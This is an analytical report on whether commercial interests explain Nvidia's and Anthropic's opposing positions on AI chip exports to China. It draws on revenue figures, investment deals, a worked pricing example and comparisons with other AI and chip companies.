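Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely to China, and Anthropic would face weaker competitors if Nvidia couldn't. Each has hinted that the other is protecting its business. Nvidia accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Anthropic answered Nvidia's "tall tales" statement by saying that national security was bigger than any one company's interest. A self-interested argument can still be correct, so the companies' motives don't show whether chip sales are dangerous. But those motives affect how far to trust either company on matters outsiders can't check, such as how carefully Nvidia vets its customers or how dangerous Anthropic's unreleased models are.

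### What Nvidia stands to gain

On 28 May 2025 Huang told investors that "the $50 billion China market is effectively closed to US industry", Fierce Sensors reports. That figure was for the whole market, presumably for a year, and Nvidia would have had to share it with Huawei. It equalled about 28% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the time, based on quarterly revenue of $44.1 billion. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, and at that rate $50 billion would be about 11% of annual revenue, though Chinese demand has probably grown since Huang made his estimate.

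Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. Sales of $50 billion would leave it with roughly $37 billion, or $25 billion if the US government took a quarter of the proceeds, as it does on H200 sales.

After the April 2025 restriction on the H20, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy (NVIDIA, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter, and it expected to lose another $8 billion in H20 revenue in the following one (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had already warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion when Anthropic published its post on chip controls on 30 April. Nvidia issued the "tall tales" statement the next day, and the timing may explain some of the scorn.

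China now contributes very little to Nvidia's revenue. The H200 brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia has doubled its revenue in a year without the Chinese market, so it doesn't need that market to prosper, though it would still like the chance to return.

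Huang's warnings about Huawei also concern a commercial danger to Nvidia. He says that America must not lose the world's AI infrastructure to China, and Nvidia would lose customers if that happened. If Huawei used a protected home market to grow and then took a tenth of Nvidia's sales outside China, Nvidia would lose about $46 billion a year at its present size, nearly as much as Huang estimates the whole Chinese market is worth.

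Nvidia gains from having many customers as well as large ones. Its biggest buyers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own AI chips and could come to need fewer of Nvidia's. Revenue from smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, while figures from secwatch.observer imply that revenue from the biggest buyers grew about 70%.

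Open-weight models help create such customers. A hospital that subscribes to Claude leaves the choice of chips to Anthropic, which may use Google's or Amazon's. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model instead, it has to buy or rent chips itself, probably Nvidia's. Olson makes the same point about Huang's support for open models, arguing that Nvidia's market could be massive if many competitors to Anthropic thrive.

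*Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia joined a €3 billion funding round in September 2026 for Mistral, a French developer known for open-weight models. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share such models. Huang had signed the July open letter in favour of open weights before Nvidia announced the purchase. Nvidia's financial interest in open-weight models doesn't weaken the letter's arguments about independent research and hidden faults, but it would have given the company good reason to sign without believing them.

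Nvidia also has an interest in opposing a slowdown. It has promised its suppliers $390 billion for parts and manufacturing. If AI developers agreed to train new models more slowly, as Amodei proposes, Nvidia could end up paying for chips that nobody had ordered.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

A ban on chip sales costs Anthropic no Chinese revenue, because it doesn't offer Claude in China. But it could lose a lot of business to Chinese competitors elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if customers leave.

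A Chinese model that was nearly as good as Claude and much cheaper could force Anthropic to cut its prices while most of its costs stayed the same. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. A 20% price cut, with no increase in use, would have reduced revenue by $2.3 billion without reducing that spending.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that people who copy or distil its models could help competitors launch cheaper products. Anthropic also warns that strict rules in the West could let developers in less regulated countries move faster. Amodei supports strict rules, and they would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if Chinese developers were short of chips. His policies on safety and exports therefore support each other commercially as well as strategically.

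Chip controls would only partly protect Anthropic from Chinese competition. They slow the training of new Chinese models and limit how many foreign customers a Chinese company can serve from its own data centres. But once a developer has published a model's weights, an American cloud company can run it on American chips. A model such as Kimi K3 therefore competes with Claude for customers in the United States, however few chips China has.

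Anthropic also needs chips. Compute is its largest operating expense, and it describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive" in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that export restrictions have already affected where chips go and that further changes could affect the price of computing power, Zhou reports. If chip prices rise, Anthropic's long contracts let it keep the capacity it has already ordered on the agreed terms, while competitors who buy later pay more.

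Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and supply it with chips (Trainium and TPUs, respectively) that compete with Nvidia's. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip costs through notes at 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A suspicious reader might conclude from these ties that Anthropic attacks Nvidia on behalf of its investors.

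But it isn't clear that a ban on sales to China would help those investors. If Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it will try to sell it to an American customer who might otherwise have rented Google's or Amazon's. On the other hand, Nvidia's Chinese orders use memory and manufacturing capacity that Google and Amazon also need. Nobody has published an estimate of which effect is larger. Anthropic's access to other chips probably matters more because it leaves the company freer to annoy Nvidia.

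### Illustration: 100 chips, with and without Chinese buyers

An example with invented numbers shows when the two companies' interests conflict. A vendor has 100 identical chips. At $30,000 each, US buyers want 100 and Chinese buyers want 40. Each group wants 20 fewer for every $10,000 increase in price. One US buyer is a lab that competes with Chinese developers, and it always gets a tenth of the chips that stay in the United States.

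If the vendor can sell only to US buyers, it sells all 100 chips at $30,000. If it can also sell to Chinese buyers, the two groups want 140 chips at that price, so it raises the price to $40,000, at which US buyers want 80 and Chinese buyers want 20. In the last column, the vendor can have more chips made, so it keeps the price at $30,000 and supplies everyone.

| | US buyers only | US and Chinese buyers, fixed supply | US and Chinese buyers, growing supply |
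|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Price per chip | $30,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Vendor's revenue | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Lab's chips | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Lab's total cost | $300,000 | $320,000 | $300,000 |
| Chips for the lab's Chinese competitors | 0 | 20 | 40 |

If supply is fixed, opening the Chinese market raises the vendor's revenue by a third. The lab pays 7% more in total for a fifth fewer chips, and its Chinese competitors get 20 chips. If supply grows, the lab's costs don't change, but its Chinese competitors get 40 chips instead of 20. The lab then has no reason to complain about cost, but more reason to complain about competition.

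Scarcity gives a single lab only a weak motive to support export controls. If supply is fixed, a ban on Chinese sales gives the lab two more chips but gives other US buyers 18 more. Many of those 18 could go to OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's closest competitors.

The vendor's gain depends on whether it raises its price. Nvidia doesn't auction its chips, and in a shortage it often makes customers wait instead of charging them as much as they would pay. If the vendor in the example had only 100 chips and kept its price at $30,000, it would earn $3.0 million whoever bought them, so access to China would be worth nothing to it for the time being. Nvidia's campaign makes more commercial sense if the company can increase production, or if it holds chips that nobody else wants, as it did with the H20s in April 2025.

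The real market is somewhere between the last two columns. Makers of high-bandwidth memory can't build new factories in a few months, and the H200 needs the same scarce memory as newer chips. But supply is growing fast. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose by 40% in one quarter, from $279 billion to $390 billion.

Worry about Chinese competition explains Anthropic's proposals better than worry about the price of chips does. A company that mainly wanted more chips for itself could be satisfied with the GAIN AI Act's approach, which would have let American customers buy first and China buy what was left. Anthropic wants no sales of powerful chips to China even when there are enough for everyone. A lab afraid of losing customers would want that, but so would one afraid of what the Chinese government might do with advanced AI. The proposals can't be used to distinguish these two motives, because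 both depend on how many chips Chinese developers have.

### Nvidia's investment in Anthropic

On 18 November 2025, less than seven months after the "tall tales" statement, Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, running on Nvidia chips. It also made an initial commitment to use up to a gigawatt of computing capacity on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Engineers from Anthropic and Nvidia would adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips and help shape future Nvidia chips to suit Claude.

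Nvidia was likely to get some of its money back, since Microsoft has to buy Nvidia's systems to supply what Anthropic ordered. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) described the deal as a sign that the big AI and cloud companies were tying their businesses together even though they compete. Anthropic kept Amazon as its main cloud provider and training partner.

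Anthropic has come to depend much more on Nvidia chips since then. In May 2026 it agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). IDC (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at the SpaceX site and argued that the deal confirmed Nvidia's dominance. It considered Anthropic a useful test of this because the company relies so heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips. By October the agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion, Forlini reports. Anthropic has also signed a six-year, $10 billion contract for a data centre in Norway with Vera Rubin chips, according to Forkast.

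Nvidia then offered to invest again. On 12 September 2026, CNA's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic's mega IPO* reported that Nvidia was considering putting up to $10 billion into Anthropic's first public sale of shares. Nvidia later agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public one, according to Garfinkle's *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang's dramatic exit* (2026). Anthropic went public in November in what Olson calls the largest such offering in history. When Huang returned to Nvidia a few days later, Anthropic's shares fell while other technology shares rose.

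### Why the quarrel survived the deal

Two weeks after the 2025 announcement, Chhabra asked senators to stop H200 sales to China. Seven weeks later, Amodei compared the sales to arming North Korea. Huang also continued the dispute, complaining in July 2026 of companies that hoped for "regulations to their advantage". In September, with the second investment under discussion, he told the Dreamforce audience that AI needed no new laws.

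The business Nvidia and Anthropic do together has little to do with China. Nvidia earns money from the chips that run Claude whether or not it can sell in China, and Anthropic can use those chips while asking the government to keep other chips out of China. Neither company announced any public policy conditions as part of their deal.

Each company would also have hurt its own business by punishing the other. If Nvidia had made chips harder for Anthropic to get, it would have pushed a fast-growing customer towards Google and Amazon. Anthropic could in principle move more of its work to their chips, but it needs more compute than any one supplier has been able to provide. It also can't count on those two to be neutral. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers are also competitors and might put their own needs first, according to Forlini.

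Nvidia's investment gives it little control over what Anthropic says. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic was worth around a trillion dollars when it went public. At that valuation, Nvidia's $10 billion investment, equal to two weeks of its profit, would buy about 1% of the company.

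The deal therefore made a public argument riskier for both companies without removing the conflict behind it. An explanation based on interests would predict roughly this, since $10 billion paid once is small beside a Chinese market that Huang values at $50 billion. But Amodei didn't need to mention nuclear weapons to protect Anthropic from Chinese competition, since Chhabra had made the same case to the Senate in measured terms. Amodei chose to insult a new investor in front of the world's business press, which suggests he was either very sure Nvidia wouldn't retaliate or willing to take the risk.

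### Costs the companies have accepted

Commercial interest is easy to apply as an explanation and hard to disprove, because almost any policy helps a company in some way. Actions that cost a company money are a better test of the explanation.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million a year would have been about 4% of the $4.5 billion a year that Anthropic was earning that summer. Few fast-growing companies that need money for chips voluntarily give up that much revenue.

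Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers had commercial advantages too. Such a customer could use Claude's answers to train a competing model, so Anthropic was giving up sales partly to protect future ones. The ban also made its demand for export controls look consistent, because calling chip sales to China dangerous while selling Claude to Chinese companies abroad would have been awkward. The ban shows that Anthropic will give up revenue now for something it values more, but that could be security or a longer lead over its competitors.

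Commercial interests less easily explain Anthropic's support for export controls when the controls apply to models. The Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic supported, would have covered its own future models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Zhou, and it has told investors that the same thing could happen again. About a month later, Amodei was still asking for strict controls on chips. He could consistently want chip controls and dislike model controls, but a company that supported controls only because they hurt others might have become more cautious after facing restrictions itself.

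Anthropic lost government business and the president's goodwill in its dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits have no obvious connection with chip sales, so they don't prove that Anthropic's views on China are sincere, but they make it harder to believe that its stated principles are only a sales technique.

Mowshowitz provides evidence in the other direction. He reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access even if other companies didn't, but it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors are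 legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit in its charter. This allows them to sacrifice profit, but the law doesn't specify how much.

Comparable cases are hard to find for Nvidia. It stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large customer, but only after investigators had asked for its records. It made tracking compulsory for some foreign cloud companies when Congress was about to question Huang. It accepted the government's 25% share of H200 sales because the alternative was no sales. Huang conceded in December 2026 that America should get the best chips first, but this also did little harm to Nvidia's business.

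Huang may still be sincere. He built Nvidia by persuading programmers to depend on its software, so he may believe that America can gain influence over China in the same way. Exporting chips fits both his beliefs and Nvidia's interests, and so far he hasn't had to choose between them. His support for chip exports therefore adds little to the evidence he can offer for them.

### Which came first, the view or the interest?

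Amodei worried about dangerous AI before he had a company to protect. In 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda on how AI systems could cause harmful accidents. The paper dealt with the behaviour of the systems and didn't propose limits on trade.

Amodei's views on chips are more recent, but they too came before serious Chinese competition. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to chips, to keep its lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. DeepSeek was founded that month and had released nothing, and no Chinese model was taking customers from Claude. Fear of losing sales to DeepSeek therefore can't explain the opinion he gave then. But he already ran a business that stood to gain from an American lead, so the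 timing doesn't rule out commercial motives altogether.

In February 2025 he said in an interview that the Diffusion Rule was of "less immediate concern to me because it's farther up in the supply chain" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Two months later his company was pressing the government to keep the rule and tighten it. DeepSeek had become famous in January, so a growing fear of competition might explain the change, but so might the approaching deadline for comments on the rule.

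The same test can't separate Huang's position from Nvidia's commercial interest, because Nvidia was already selling to China when Washington first restricted AI chips. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in the last full financial year before the restrictions. By May 2023 Huang was warning that if Chinese companies couldn't buy chips from the United States, they would build their own. He has held that position ever since, and Nvidia has had a commercial interest in it throughout.

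### What other companies did

If interests determined policy, companies in similar positions would take similar sides. AMD largely fits this prediction. It sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's and also designed a weaker version for China. When Washington restricted that chip in April 2025, AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million, about 3% of its previous year's revenue. Nvidia's H20 charge was about the same share of its revenue. The two companies lobbied together against the chip provisions in the defence bill in September 2026. But AMD has had no comparable public fight with Anthropic, which also uses AMD's chips.

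Microsoft's business explains why it opposed one restriction and supported another. In February 2025 it argued that the Diffusion Rule "goes beyond what's needed", Jones reports. The rule would have limited how many chips Microsoft could install in data centres in much of the world. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, and that people at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they did too. The bill, which Anthropic also backed, would have given priority to American buyers, including Microsoft and Amazon.

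Microsoft and Amazon therefore wanted freedom to use chips abroad and priority in buying them, consistent with the illustration's fixed-supply column for a large US buyer. Both could take these positions without believing that powerful AI would arrive by 2027 or that it might be dangerous.

Google is harder to place in any camp because it designs AI chips, rents them out, develops frontier models and owns part of Anthropic. In its response to the White House consultation that Anthropic also answered in March 2025, Google criticised the Diffusion Rule for burdening American cloud companies. A stricter rule might have held back Chinese competitors to its Gemini models, but Google put its cloud business first. It also signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, although it sells closed models.

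OpenAI is the most useful comparison with Anthropic because it also keeps its best models private, spends heavily on compute and loses business if a cheap Chinese model is good enough. Its response to the March 2025 consultation partly resembled Anthropic's in proposing to keep a three-tier system with China in the lowest tier. But in August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his instinct was that restricting chips wouldn't work, because people would find ways around it. OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter that Anthropic declined to sign.

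OpenAI and Anthropic have very similar businesses but reached different conclusions about chip controls, so their leaders' beliefs, or at least their judgement of what would work, must account for part of the difference. Nvidia's investments don't fully explain it. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, ten times what it offered Anthropic two months later. But Altman made his remark before that announcement, and Anthropic kept criticising Nvidia after accepting its money.

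These comparisons show a commercial divide between Nvidia and AMD, which want to sell, and large buyers, which want to be served first. This is not a simple split between chip sellers and safety-focused labs, because Microsoft and Amazon are on the buyers' side for reasons unrelated to safety, and both also design chips. Anthropic is the only large lab that has run a sustained public campaign to keep chips from China.

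The public quarrel is mainly between two companies, and their leaders' personalities intensify it. AMD could take over Nvidia's case for selling to China almost unchanged. It is harder to think of a company that would take over Anthropic's case for export controls. Microsoft and Amazon might keep asking for American buyers to get priority, but that would still allow Nvidia to sell the remaining chips to China.
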